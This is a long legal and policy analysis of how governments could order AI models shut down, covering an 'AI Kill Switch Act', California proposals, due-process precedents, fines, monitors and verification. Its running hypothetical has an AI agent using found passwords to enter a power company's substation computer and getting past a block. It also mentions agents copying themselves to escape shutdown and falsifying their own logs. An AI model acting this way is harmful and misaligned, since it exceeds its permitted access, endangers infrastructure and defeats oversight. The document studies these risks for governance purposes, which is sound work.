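The developer would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The developer would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

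A developer that used the full 48 hours would therefore have an answer within seven days, about half the time an NRC motion usually takes. But the review would be a weaker check. At the NRC, the staff who defend an order have to persuade a presiding officer. Under the bill, the Secretary who gave the order would also review it, and could reject the petition by doing nothing. The bill sets no standard of evidence for the review. The Secretary would have to explain the order to Congress, with no deadline, but would not have to give the developer any reasons.

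Anthropic had to guess at the government's reasons when it suspended Fable 5 in June. Congress could prevent this from happening again by copying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule that an order must state the facts behind it and why it can't wait.

The bill is better on preparation. Within 90 days of its passage, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring developers to be technically able to shut their systems down. Officials would also have to publish voluntary standards for doing so, but these would not be due for 180 days, so developers might have to build the shutdown capability before seeing them.

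### California's shutdown and research cap

In *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published in November, California's Government Operations Agency also proposed shutting a model down before a court reviews the order. The agency had consulted the state's emergency services office and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, a specialist in AI and law at Johns Hopkins University. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

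A court would judge the developer's case more independently than the Secretary would under the federal bill, but court review could be slow unless the legislature set a deadline. Judges would need technical help, particularly if the state's evidence consisted of tests that the developer said it could not reproduce.

The agency would also require developers to prepare ways to contain a dangerous model and to have those measures verified, as the Governor of California describes. Developers would use several layers of containment, so that one failure would not leave the model free to act. One layer might limit what the model can log in to, a second might monitor its network traffic, and a third might cut the power to its servers. The layers must not share a weakness, such as an administrator's password that controls all three, because an agent that stole it could disable them all.

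The state would impose the proposed cap on recursive self-improvement only if automated research became too dangerous. Unlike a shutdown order, which stops an existing system, the cap would slow the development of the next one.

Officials might cap the computing power that AI systems can use for experiments that no person has approved. A cap would be harder to enforce, because the work happens inside the company and no customer would notice a violation. If such experiments use 20% of the example firm's research computers, an emergency order could freeze the share at 20% or cut it to 5%. Inspectors could check the records of which program started each experiment, but they would also need to question the employees who approve experiments to make sure the approvals are real.

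### How a model differs from a reactor

An AI model can be harder to shut down than a reactor, which stays in one place and whose output the grid operator can monitor. The model is a set of files that can run in many data centers at once, including ones owned by cloud companies or customers. If the example firm runs every copy itself, it can stop them all within minutes. If it has let banks or government agencies run the agent on their own computers, it needs their help to stop those copies. If it has published the weights, no order can recall them. An agent that had copied itself to an outside computer would also keep running after the firm switched off its own servers.

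It is also hard to tell from outside whether a model has stopped running. The firm could rename it or retrain it slightly and claim it was a different product. An order should therefore cover every version built on the same weights, and inspectors should be able to see what the firm's servers are running.

Customers' dependence on the developer is a bigger problem. When Peach Bottom closed, the company's customers still had electricity because other power plants supplied it. Electricity is the same whichever plant produces it, and grid operators keep spare capacity for sudden failures. AI agents are less interchangeable. A customer that switches agents must connect the new one to its systems, rewrite the instructions and test the results, which could take weeks.

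The rivals may also lack the capacity to take over the work. Suppose the example firm does 30% of all the work companies give to agents, and its rivals could expand by 10% at short notice. Since the rivals do the other 70%, they could take on another 7% of the total, less than a quarter of the work the firm's customers had lost. The rest would have to wait, or be done by people if the customers still employed anyone who could do it.

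An immediate shutdown would be an expensive nuisance for most customers, but it could be dangerous for a hospital that uses the agent to schedule operations or a power company that uses it to plan repairs. The AI Kill Switch Act would require officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when they wrote the rule on shutdown capability. But the emergency power requires only a proportionate response, so an official in a hurry might not check which hospitals would lose the service.

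An earlier version of the model is the quickest substitute, because customers have already connected their systems to it. But it may share the flaw, and it uses computers that the developer would rather use for newer models. A law could require developers to keep one older version ready for critical customers and limit it to reading files and suggesting steps for a person to carry out. Those customers should practice switching to it at least once a year, or they may discover in an emergency that it no longer works with their systems.

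Another difference is that a developer can keep using a model internally after public access ends. The example firm's engineers may use the agent to write software, run experiments and help build its successor, and the agent could enter outsiders' systems during that work too. Shutting down public access could even increase internal use by freeing the computers that had served customers. A law that covers only products on the market would not apply to internal use.

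An order shouldn't ban internal use entirely, because engineers have to run the agent to find the fault. The order against Peach Bottom let staff keep working on the reactors as long as the reactors stayed cold. An equivalent order for an AI developer would let engineers run the agent only to investigate the fault, and only on computers with no connection to the internet or the firm's other systems.

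A developer can stop a model in minutes and restart it nearly as fast, whereas operators have to cool a nuclear reactor carefully and need days to restart it even when nothing is wrong. A brief precautionary shutdown of a model is therefore practical, as long as the customers who depend on it have a fallback.

### The first 54 hours at the example firm

Suppose Congress has passed a law that includes the NRC's rules on stated reasons and adequate evidence, sets the federal bill's 48-hour deadline for a petition, and requires an independent officer to decide within five days. At 8 a.m. on a Monday, a power company reports that the example firm's agent has logged in to a computer that can disconnect substations. A customer had asked the agent to compare electricity prices. The agent changed nothing, but this is the fourth intrusion and by far the most alarming.

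| Hours since the report | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The power company disconnects the computer. Officials call the firm and demand the agent's logs |
| 3 | The logs show that the agent found a password in a shared file. Two other copies used passwords in the same way the day before. The safety team tells investigators that the chief executive refused its earlier request for a suspension |
| 6 | Officials issue the order, stating these facts and why they cannot wait for a hearing |
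| 7 | The firm accepts no new tasks and blocks the agent from every system that its customer has not listed |
| 10 | Running tasks save their work and stop. Hospitals and other critical customers switch to an earlier version that can only read files and make suggestions |
| 18 | Cloud companies and customers that run their own copies confirm that they have stopped them. The firm cancels the agent's passwords |
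| 30 | The firm confirms under oath that it has obeyed. It stores the weights and logs, and inspectors check its servers |
| 54 | The firm's deadline to petition for reconsideration passes |

The firm has three hours to let running tasks finish safely, because an abrupt stop can also do damage. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a company's payroll records, for example, could leave some employees in both systems and others in neither. The delay is tolerable because the block at hour 7 should prevent the agent from entering another outsider's computer. If the agent enters one anyway, the firm should stop every copy at once and accept the damage from stopping abruptly.

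Officials can make a strong case for a full shutdown until outside testers have spent a few days trying to defeat the block. The agent has already got past one set of limits by finding a password, and by hour 6 nobody has tested the new block. The chief executive could reasonably ask why the block is not enough, since it would stop the kind of intrusion that officials know about and let the agent keep earning some money. If the block holds up in testing, the case for keeping the whole agent offline becomes much weaker.

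The firm could also argue that the agent did no harm at the power company. Under the NRC's standard, officials would point to the logs, which show three copies of the agent misusing passwords within two days. The logs are reliable evidence that the copies share a fault, though they don't establish how likely a blackout is. A single report from the power company, without logs, would be much closer to suspicion.

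If the firm petitions at the last moment, the officer must decide within seven days of the order. By then the firm has lost $280 million, and its customers perhaps another $190 million. If the agent could cause $100 billion of harm, the shutdown is worth this combined cost if it lowers the probability of that harm by at least about half a percentage point. A reduction of that size is easy to believe after an intrusion into a computer that controls substations.

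The firm can meet the timetable only if it has prepared before the emergency. It needs a list of everyone who runs a copy of the agent, a list of critical customers, a recently tested earlier version of the agent, and an employee with the authority to stop the agent at any hour without asking the chief executive. If officials have to compile those lists after they issue the order, the firm will probably miss the 30-hour mark, and some hospitals may learn of the shutdown when their software stops responding.

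## Who gives the order and how the firm can contest it

The example firm loses its agent on a Monday and may wait seven days for a ruling on its petition. The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking property without due process of law, which ordinarily requires a hearing first. The Supreme Court has let officials act before a hearing in some cases, and an AI shutdown order would probably have to resemble those cases to survive a challenge.

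### Three cases in which officials acted first

On May 20, 1946, federal officials took over the Long Beach Federal Savings and Loan Association in California without notice or a hearing. They accused it of operating unlawfully and unsafely under unfit managers, but did not claim that it was insolvent. They later alleged that the president had withdrawn money without proper vouchers and that a director had removed a $50,000 check during an examination. Shareholders sued, and a lower court held the law unconstitutional and removed the conservator.

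The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947). Justice Robert Jackson called the procedure "drastic" but accepted it because a savings institution could not keep its credit during an investigation, and because supervisors had almost always acted this way. The association could demand a hearing within 14 days of the takeover. It had also accepted a federal charter that allowed such takeovers, so it could not keep the charter while challenging its conditions.

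*Fahey* is a useful precedent for intervening in a firm because of its conduct. Jackson thought that settled banking practice made up for the statute's lack of explicit standards. But an AI developer has no charter, and officials have no long practice of taking over developers, so an AI law would have to state the grounds for intervention much more fully.

In the last four months of 1948, the U.S. government seized shipments of Nutrilite, a vitamin supplement, eleven times. Officials thought the booklet sold with it was misleading, though nobody claimed that the supplement was harmful. The law required an official to find probable cause but did not require a hearing before the seizures. The Supreme Court allowed them in *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950). It held that when only property rights are involved, it is enough for the owner to have a chance at a hearing and a judicial decision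 "at some stage". The Court reasoned that if a court could halt the seizures until it had heard the case, the public would lose the quick protection that Congress intended.

The food and drug officials could not seize anything unless the Attorney General agreed and filed a lawsuit. Jackson still dissented. The trial judges had found that the government spread its lawsuits across the country to harass the company and damage its business before any trial, and the majority did not address that finding.

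The third case, *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), concerned the president of an Iowa bank. A grand jury indicted him on December 10, 1986, for making false statements to the FDIC, which suspended him on January 20, 1987. He asked for a hearing on January 30, and the agency scheduled one for February 18. The statute allowed 30 days to hold the hearing and another 60 to decide. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously accepted that timetable, and thought even the full 90 days would be justified in many cases. It weighed the harm of delay to the banker, the government's reasons for the delay and the chance that the suspension was a mistake. That chance was small because a grand jury independent of the FDIC had already found probable cause.

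The justices contrasted this with *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), in which a state suspended a horse trainer for 15 days after a horse failed a drug test. The state could suspend him before a hearing, but it had to offer one almost immediately, because otherwise he might have served the whole suspension before the state had to prove anything.

### Testing the AI proposals against these cases

In all three main cases, Congress had decided that delay would harm the public, something besides the official's own opinion made a baseless order less likely, and a hearing was available afterwards. The intrusion at the power company easily meets the first condition. Whether an order against the example firm met the other two would depend on how Congress wrote the law.

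The AI Kill Switch Act would provide little independent assurance that an order is justified. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult other officials, but they could not block an order, and they work for the same president. A written finding by outside testers, or by the licensed verifier that the FRONTIER Act would require, would be much closer to the assurance that the grand jury provided in *Mallen*.

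The later hearing is a bigger problem. Outside the Secretary's own department, the firm could challenge an order only in the federal appeals court in Washington. Appeals courts normally work from a written record and hear no witnesses, but the bill does not require the Secretary to compile a record, so the firm might never get to question the government's evidence. The judges could send the case back for a proper hearing, but a ten-day shutdown would be over by then. The Court had the same concern about the horse trainer.

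California's proposal, in which a court would review the shutdown afterwards, fits the precedents better, provided the court acts quickly. *Fahey* shows how long a promised hearing can be delayed. The shareholders' own lawsuit blocked the first hearing. According to the Ninth Circuit, the board ordered another in September 1949, more than three years after the takeover, and a judge blocked that one too.

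### Fines after SEC v. Jarkesy

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in many civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission cannot impose fines for securities fraud in its own hearings. The Court reasoned that fines are a punishment that courts of law traditionally imposed, and that the charge closely resembled ordinary fraud. It kept an exception for "public rights", a loosely defined group of matters, such as taxes and immigration, that Congress may leave to officials.

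Bank regulators have so far kept their in-house hearings. The Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026) describes two appeals court decisions in their favor. In *Ortega* (2025), the Fifth Circuit let the OCC fine two bank officers without a jury, because Congress and the executive have long controlled the regulation of national and insured banks. The fines were $250,000 each, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center. In *Bonan* (2026), the Seventh Circuit upheld the FDIC's process, reasoning that "unsafe or unsound practice" did not come from the common law, the rules judges developed through their decisions.

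An AI regulator could not rely on a similar history. It would also have to deal with *Intuit v. FTC*, a March 2026 decision in which the Fifth Circuit extended *Jarkesy* beyond fines. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had issued only a cease-and-desist order, which told Intuit to stop advertising its products as free. The judges held that a court still had to decide the case because deceptive advertising resembled traditional fraud. The government did not appeal to the Supreme Court.

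A developer could make the same argument about an agent that enters other people's computers, since that closely resembles trespass. Congress could reduce the risk by writing detailed technical duties. The Third Circuit let the Federal Aviation Administration keep its own hearings over hazardous cargo because its rules were specific and had no real common-law equivalent. A rule requiring a developer to keep a record of every login for a year would be easier to defend on this ground than a general duty to be careful. The Supreme Court has agreed to hear *Sun Valley*, which may clarify the exception.

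On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the Federal Communications Commission's fines by eight votes to one because no one has to pay them until the government wins a jury trial, in which the agency's findings carry no weight. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests that Congress could copy this design. The AI Kill Switch Act would instead let the Secretary impose fines after a hearing within the department. A developer would almost certainly cite *Jarkesy* to challenge those fines.

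None of this prevents an emergency shutdown. If Congress assigned the later hearing to a federal judge, that would answer the objection in *Intuit* and give the firm the hearing that due process requires.

### Trump v. Slaughter

For 90 years, Congress could protect members of many federal commissions from dismissal unless they neglected their duties or did something wrong. The U.S. Supreme Court removed most of that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. It held, by six votes to three, that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners for any reason, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed the protection.

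The ruling directly concerned only the FTC. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the justices counted writing binding rules, deciding cases and suing private parties as executive power. A commission that could shut down AI models would do all three. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) concluded that the NRC is now under the president's direct control, with no exception for safety. Gargano (2026) wrote in *New Supreme Court ruling creates streamlined path for President Trump to remove* that the decision also directly affects the FDIC. Many of the mechanisms that an AI law might borrow therefore come from agencies that have lost their independence.

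The Federal Reserve is an exception. In a separate case decided the same day, the Court upheld the protection of its governors because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". An AI commission would have no such tradition.

Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority for a commission's decisions. Limits on how many members may come from one party also survive for now, although Cooley's *Supreme Court Expands Presidential Authority Over Independent Federal Agencies* notes that they may be vulnerable too. Suppose an AI commission had five members, no more than three from one party, and needed four votes to extend a shutdown beyond the first week. At least one member from outside the president's party would have to agree. The president could fire those members, but the commission would then have fewer than four members and the shutdown would lapse. That would protect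 a disfavored company, but it could also put a dangerous product back on the market.

### A secretary, a commission, a state or a judge

A cabinet secretary can act within hours and has access to classified intelligence. But the president can fire the secretary at any time, and the secretary may know little about AI. The secretary is therefore a reasonable choice to issue the first order, but would be a poor judge of whether it was right.

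A commission could build up expertise and would need several members to agree before acting, so it would be somewhat less likely to act on a mistake or a grudge. It would also be slower. After *Slaughter*, its members no longer have job security, so its main advantages are its staff and its voting rules.

A state agency would be outside the president's control, and *Slaughter* does not stop a state from protecting its own officials from dismissal. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that states have a political opening and a moral duty to act on AI unless Congress does. California is the obvious candidate because several leading developers have their headquarters there. But a state would usually lack classified evidence, Congress could override its law, and a governor could hold a grudge against a developer just as easily as a president could.

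Federal judges are the most independent option because they have lifetime tenure and no stake in the policy. They can also act quickly, as they do when they approve search warrants within hours after hearing only the government's side. But a judge who had never seen the firm's logs might find it hard to tell at short notice whether three misused passwords were a minor problem or the start of a disaster.

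Because these strengths suit different stages, the secretary could stop the agent for a few days, and a judge could then decide whether it stayed offline. Officials would have little to gain from a poorly justified order, because they would soon have to defend it before a judge the president could not fire.

### Political misuse and free speech

Londoño (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. Londoño works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that is usually skeptical of regulation, but the concern does not depend on that outlook, since Judge Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism.

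A shutdown power would be more tempting to misuse than the Pentagon's blacklist was, because it could cut off every customer at once. The AI Kill Switch Act's broad definition of a loss of control would make misuse easier. An official who disliked a chatbot's answers about an election could claim that the chatbot had an unintended political goal and order the company to shut it down. A court might well reject that claim, but the chatbot could still be offline on election day.

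*Ewing* would not help the government much in such a case, because it covered only property rights. Officials who want to stop speech in advance face stricter rules. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor had to go to court promptly and prove that the film was unprotected. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a model's answers. But logging in to a power company's computer is conduct, and the example firm would struggle to call it expression. An AI law could separate expression from conduct by barring any order based only on the views in a model's lawful answers.

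In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when using it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is fairly clear about the first two, but its triggers are so broad that it is less clear about when using the switch would be justified.

### Why officials may need to act before a judge does

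Representative Ted Lieu argued that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). He and a Republican colleague introduced a bill after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into a major repository of computer code.

How much a delay matters depends on the evidence. Suppose a judge needs two days to hear both sides. At the example firm's original rate of three intrusions in 60 days, the chance of another during the wait is about 10% (1 − e⁻⁰·¹). A typical intrusion costs $10 million, so officials could usually wait. But the power company's logs record three copies of the agent misusing passwords within two days. If that rate continues, the chance of another intrusion within two days is about 95% (1 − e⁻³), and the next computer breached might control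 something more important than the last. Officials should not have to wait in that situation.

Developers could still face shutdown orders even if no new shutdown power were created. The Commerce Department has already taken two models offline with an unexplained letter, under an export law that exempts most such decisions from the usual judicial review. Buchalter (2026) notes that courts can still strike down arbitrary agency action after *Slaughter*, but the export law's exemption makes that protection much weaker for export orders.

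A narrow statute would therefore be better for developers and the public, but only if it replaced the vaguer power. The AI Kill Switch Act does not address export controls, so officials could avoid its conditions by sending another letter. Congress could close that gap by allowing export controls on a model only when officials are actually worried about foreign access.

### Which safeguards would help

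An expiry date on orders would probably do the most to prevent misuse. If an order lapses after 14 days unless a judge extends it, officials have to produce their evidence quickly, and the firm does not have to win a lawsuit to get its product back. The law would also have to stop officials from reissuing the same order without new facts. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for orders.

Written reasons are nearly as valuable, and officials could write them in perhaps an hour. Courts generally judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, so the agency cannot easily replace a weak explanation with a better one during the lawsuit. Officials could give secret evidence to the judge separately and publish a summary.

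Published criteria make unequal treatment easier to spot. If two developers have similar incidents and only the one that has criticized the president receives an order, it can point to the difference. But officials could write criteria that fit only one company, so they should publish them before an emergency and apply them to every developer above a certain size.

Technical advisers could catch honest mistakes. If Lutnick had been required to publish his own researchers' written opinion of Fable 5's safeguards within a few days, the disagreement that Anthropic later reported would have become public while the model was still offline. Advisers are less useful against deliberate misuse, because an official can choose advisers who will agree. An outside body, such as the National Academies, could select the panel in advance.

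Even a prompt report to Congress would help little if the president's party controlled both chambers and preferred not to ask questions. Sending the report to the senior members of both parties would at least give the opposition the facts.

Compensation is the hardest part to get right. The bill offers none, and in *Fahey* the Supreme Court said only that remedies might exist if supervisors destroyed an institution's credit maliciously and without cause. Paying for every shutdown that proved unnecessary would discourage justified ones, even if it seems fair. If officials rightly stopped an agent because it had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the government would owe compensation under that rule in 98 of 100 such cases, because no catastrophe would have occurred. The government should pay only if officials lacked adequate evidence when they acted, or would not have issued the order without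 an improper motive.

### The example firm's appeal

Suppose the power company reports the intrusion on Monday, March 1, 2027, and the same law applies as during the firm's first 54 hours, with a 14-day expiry date added. The chief executive had publicly attacked the president's AI policy in February.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, March 1 | At 2 p.m. officials order the agent offline and publish their reasons |
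| Wednesday, March 3 | The firm petitions just before the 48-hour deadline. It argues that the agent changed nothing, that the new block is enough and that officials left a rival's agent alone |
| Friday, March 5 | An independent officer hears both sides. Outside testers report that the agent got around the block twice in 4,000 attempts |
| Monday, March 8 | The officer upholds the order. The firm has lost $280 million |
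| Tuesday, March 9 | Officials ask a federal judge to extend the order, and the firm repairs the block |
| Friday, March 12 | The judge hears witnesses and appoints an expert to check the new tests |
| Monday, March 15 | The repaired block has held in 20,000 attempts. The judge lets the full shutdown expire but limits the agent to systems that the customer has listed |
| Friday, April 30 | The firm's 60 days to challenge the original order in the appeals court run out |

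The firm has lost $560 million by March 15. If the limited agent earns half as much as before, the firm loses $20 million a day after that. Both rulings are defensible, because the officer knew the block had failed twice and the judge knew the firm had repaired it.

Without the expiry date, the firm would have depended on the appeals court. After that court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation, Anthropic waited about five months for a ruling. Even if the example firm won, a 150-day wait would cost it $6 billion, a tenth of its cash.

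The complaint about retaliation would take longer. The firm would ask for officials' messages about the chief executive and for their records on the rival. The February speech alone would not prove much, since the logs gave officials a good reason to act against any developer, so the rival's record would matter more. If the rival's agent had also misused passwords to enter a power company's computer and officials had done nothing, the firm would have a serious case. Officials could easily explain why they treated the two companies differently if the rival's only incident was a minor intrusion months earlier.

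## Making a rich firm comply, and ending the intervention

The example firm obeyed every ruling in its appeal. Suppose instead that its chief executive keeps the agent online and treats the penalties as a cost of doing business. Officials then need a penalty that the firm would rather avoid than pay, and a way to check whether it has obeyed. If the firm still refuses, the last resort is to take control of it.

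### What a fine has to exceed

The agent earns the firm $40 million a day. If the fine for defying an order to take the agent offline is $20 million a day, the firm still gains $20 million a day by defying it.

Bank penalties are far smaller than that. The statute reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Section 8* sets three daily maximums, and the OCC's *Notification of Inflation Adjustments for Civil Money Penalties* (2025) gives the current amounts. Agencies normally raise them every January, but Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had prevented officials from producing the October 2025 price data. The table compares the maximums with what the example firm's agent earns.

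| Maximum penalty | When it applies | Time the agent needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| $12,567 a day | A bank violates a law, an order or a written agreement | 27 seconds |
| $62,829 a day | The violation is part of a pattern, costs the bank more than a minimal amount or benefits the offender | A little over 2 minutes |
| $2,513,215 a day, or 1% of the bank's assets if that is less | The bank breaks the rule knowingly, and knowingly or recklessly causes a large loss or gain | About 90 minutes |
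| 3% of worldwide annual turnover (EU AI Act) | A developer breaks the act's rules for general-purpose models | 27 days |

Banks obey orders despite these modest fines because their supervisors can impose much harsher penalties. For example, the FDIC can end a bank's deposit insurance. Existing deposits stay insured for six months to two years, but new ones are not insured, and few customers would leave their money there. No AI developer depends on the federal government in that way.

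Negligence is enough to justify the European fine, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. Refusing to give the Commission access to a model is another ground, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The fine would be about $1.1 billion for the example firm. The firm would only have to withdraw the agent in Europe, so comparing the fine with 27 days of worldwide earnings makes it look too weak. If a quarter of the agent's earnings come from Europe, the fine equals about 110 days of its earnings there. A firm that expected to defy the Commission for a year would still gain by doing so, unless the Commission fined it again.

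Defiance stops paying when

daily fine × chance of having to pay it > daily gain from defiance.

If a firm earns $40 million a day from an agent it has been ordered to withdraw, and thinks it has an 80% chance of having to pay the fine, the fine must exceed $50 million a day to make defiance unprofitable. If the order instead lets the firm sell a restricted version that earns half as much, defiance gains it only $20 million a day, and a fine above $25 million a day is enough. Officials will therefore find it easier to enforce an order that leaves a safer version on sale.

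These figures are hard to know in advance. Congress could avoid guessing by making a firm forfeit everything a product earned during the defiance, plus another 50 percent. The example firm would owe $60 million a day, which is enough if its chance of having to pay is greater than two in three.

Apple's dispute with the Dutch competition authority (ACM) shows what can happen when a fine is too small. ACM ordered Apple to let dating apps use other payment systems, and in January 2022 it began fining the company €5 million a week, up to €50 million. Apple was making about €5 million in profit every half hour. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's antitrust chief, said that Apple "essentially prefers paying periodic fines rather than comply", according to TechCentral's *Apple accused of preferring fines over obeying antitrust order* (2022). Apple met two of ACM's conditions later that year, but ACM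 has postponed enforcing a third, on the commissions that Apple charges. It is hard to tell whether the fines or the prospect of further action persuaded Apple to meet the first two.

Even a fine above $50 million a day might not make the firm comply. A chief executive who expects the next model to be worth hundreds of billions of dollars may think a year of fines is worth paying to stay ahead, especially since shareholders bear most of the cost.

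### Contempt, personal penalties and suppliers

A bank supervisor can ask a federal court to enforce its order. If the bank still refuses, it is in contempt of court, and the judge can keep raising the fine or jail the people responsible until they comply.

In 1988 a federal judge fined the city of Yonkers, New York, for refusing to carry out a housing plan meant to reduce segregation. The fine started at $100 and doubled every day, and the city council gave in as it approached $1 million a day. A fine on the example firm that started at $1 million and doubled daily would pass the agent's earnings on the seventh day. By the 16th day the total would exceed the firm's $60 billion of cash. A higher court would probably step in long before that, as one did in Yonkers by limiting the fine to $1 million a day, but the firm could not plan on paying the fines instead of complying.

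In 1994 the Supreme Court threw out more than $50 million in contempt fines against a miners' union that had repeatedly violated a complex injunction. The fines were a punishment, so the union was entitled to a jury trial. A daily fine that the firm can end at any time by switching off the agent is much easier to defend.

Apple took a contempt finding more seriously than the Dutch fines. In April 2025 a federal judge in California found that Apple had willfully violated an injunction about payments in its App Store, and referred the company and one of its executives to prosecutors. Apple changed its US rules within days, though it also appealed.

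Bank regulators can also fine individuals, with the same top limit of about $2.5 million a day, for up to six years after they leave the bank. The example firm's founder, with a stake worth $45 billion, could pay that for 49 years. A head of engineering with $20 million would run out of money in eight days. The founder cannot keep the agent running without help, so personal penalties may work mainly by making other people refuse to provide it. The law would have to stop the firm from reimbursing people for their fines.

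Suppliers are easier to influence than the firm because they have less to gain. An injunction against the firm also binds anyone, including a supplier, who knows about it and actively helps the firm violate it. If a cloud company earns $5 million a day from running the agent, a fine of $10 million a day should be enough to make it stop.

Another advantage of limits on growth is that they can be enforced through the firm's suppliers. A firm might openly defy such a limit, but it has to get chips and data centers from other companies, and a court can order those companies not to supply them. The limit also costs the firm more the longer it lasts, as the Wells Fargo asset cap did over seven years, whereas a fixed daily fine becomes a predictable expense.

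### Checking that a model is off

Once the firm takes the agent off the market, any customer can confirm that it no longer answers, but nobody outside the firm can see whether the firm's own engineers are still using it. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the agent can run at smaller, less visible sites. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concluded that cutting the electricity is unreliable, because doing so lawfully is slow and backup power keeps sites running.

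An inspector would normally start with the firm's logs, which record the programs that ran on each computer and who started them. But the firm wrote those logs and has a reason to hide violations. An AI agent may also be able to alter them. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that gives its own operator false records. The inspector should compare the logs with records that neither the firm nor the agent controls, such as a cloud provider's bills and its measurements of network traffic.

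The comparison can limit secret use but can't rule it out. Suppose the firm has 200,000 AI chips and the records account for the use of 99% of them, leaving 2,000 unexplained. If one copy of the agent needs 16 chips, those 2,000 could run 125 copies, which is too few to serve the public but plenty for a research team.

Surprise inspections have a similar limit. If 1% of the firm's servers are secretly running the agent, an inspector who checks 300 servers at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only 0.1% are, the inspector needs to check about 3,000 servers for the same chance.

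Controlling the weights is easier than watching every chip. The firm could encrypt its stored copies and give part of the key to an outside inspector, so that engineers could not open them alone. The engineers would need the inspector's help each time they ran the agent to look for the fault. Inspectors could identify exact copies elsewhere by comparing the files. Even slight retraining changes the files, so inspectors would also have to ask the agent and any suspicious model the same unusual questions and compare their answers.

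None of this would find a copy that the firm had hidden on a computer officials didn't know about. To find one, officials would have to rely on employees. Officials could question engineers separately and require the managers in charge of computing to swear that no other copies exist. A secret project needs several people to keep quiet, and each would risk prosecution to protect the firm's profits.

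Enforcing compliance takes skilled inspectors. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) supports letting companies design their own safeguards while government bodies verify their claims, but warns that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems. A state that could not test a model before release would find it even harder to prove that a hostile company had stopped using it.

### The record of corporate monitors

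A court can also appoint a monitor, an outsider who works inside a company for months or years and reports on whether it is obeying an order. The company usually pays the monitor's fees.

In 2013 a federal judge found that Apple had conspired to raise the price of e-books and appointed a lawyer, Michael Bromwich, to monitor its compliance with antitrust law. Apple objected to his fee of $1,100 an hour and to his requests to interview senior executives, and tried unsuccessfully to have the court remove him. Two years later the Justice Department recommended ending the monitoring, saying that Apple had never really cooperated with Bromwich but had improved its compliance program. A monitor can apparently improve compliance even at a rich and unwilling company, provided a judge supports him.

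In 2012, HSBC, a British bank, accepted a monitor as part of a $1.9 billion settlement over money laundering. The monitor worked there for about five years, and an appeals court ruled in 2017 that the public had no right to see his report. Such secrecy is common, so there is little public evidence of how much monitors accomplish.

Boeing's case suggests the risk of settling without an independent monitor. In 2021 the Justice Department settled a fraud charge over the 737 Max, the airliner involved in two fatal crashes, without requiring one. In January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew off a Boeing jet in flight, and the department later found that the company had breached the agreement. A monitor might not have noticed that the panel's bolts were missing, but would have been well placed to notice that Boeing was not keeping its compliance promises.

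At the example firm, the court should settle in advance the points that the Apple case left open to argument, including the monitor's fees and right to interview anyone. The monitor should report to the judge and the supervisor at the same time, and publish a version of the report without trade secrets. Cost would not be a serious objection, since fifty experts each charging $1,500 an hour for an eight-hour day would cost $600,000 a day, or 1.5% of what the agent earns. But a monitor has no power to run the company, so if the chief executive keeps defying the court, the monitor can only report it.

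### Taking control of a solvent bank

Bank law allows for that situation. Section 1821(c)(5) of title 12, as published by govinfo, the government's document service, lists the grounds for putting a bank into conservatorship or receivership. Several do not require insolvency:

- The bank willfully violates a cease-and-desist order that has become final.
- It conceals its records or assets, or refuses to let an examiner inspect them.
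- It is in an unsafe or unsound condition to do business.

The Comptroller of the Currency can appoint a conservator for a national bank without notice or a hearing, according to OpenJurist's *12 USC 203*. The bank then has 20 days to sue. The conservator takes over all the powers of the shareholders, directors and officers, so special voting shares would not keep a founder in control.

The clearest recent case involved Municipal Credit Union in New York, a type of bank that its customers own, whose chief executive, Kam Wong, embezzled nearly $10 million. Credit Union Watch (2019) reported that in May and June 2018 the state's Department of Financial Services removed the supervisory committee and then the whole board for poor oversight, and placed an administrator on the premises. On May 17, 2019, the department took possession of the credit union and made the National Credit Union Administration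 (NCUA), the federal regulator, its conservator.

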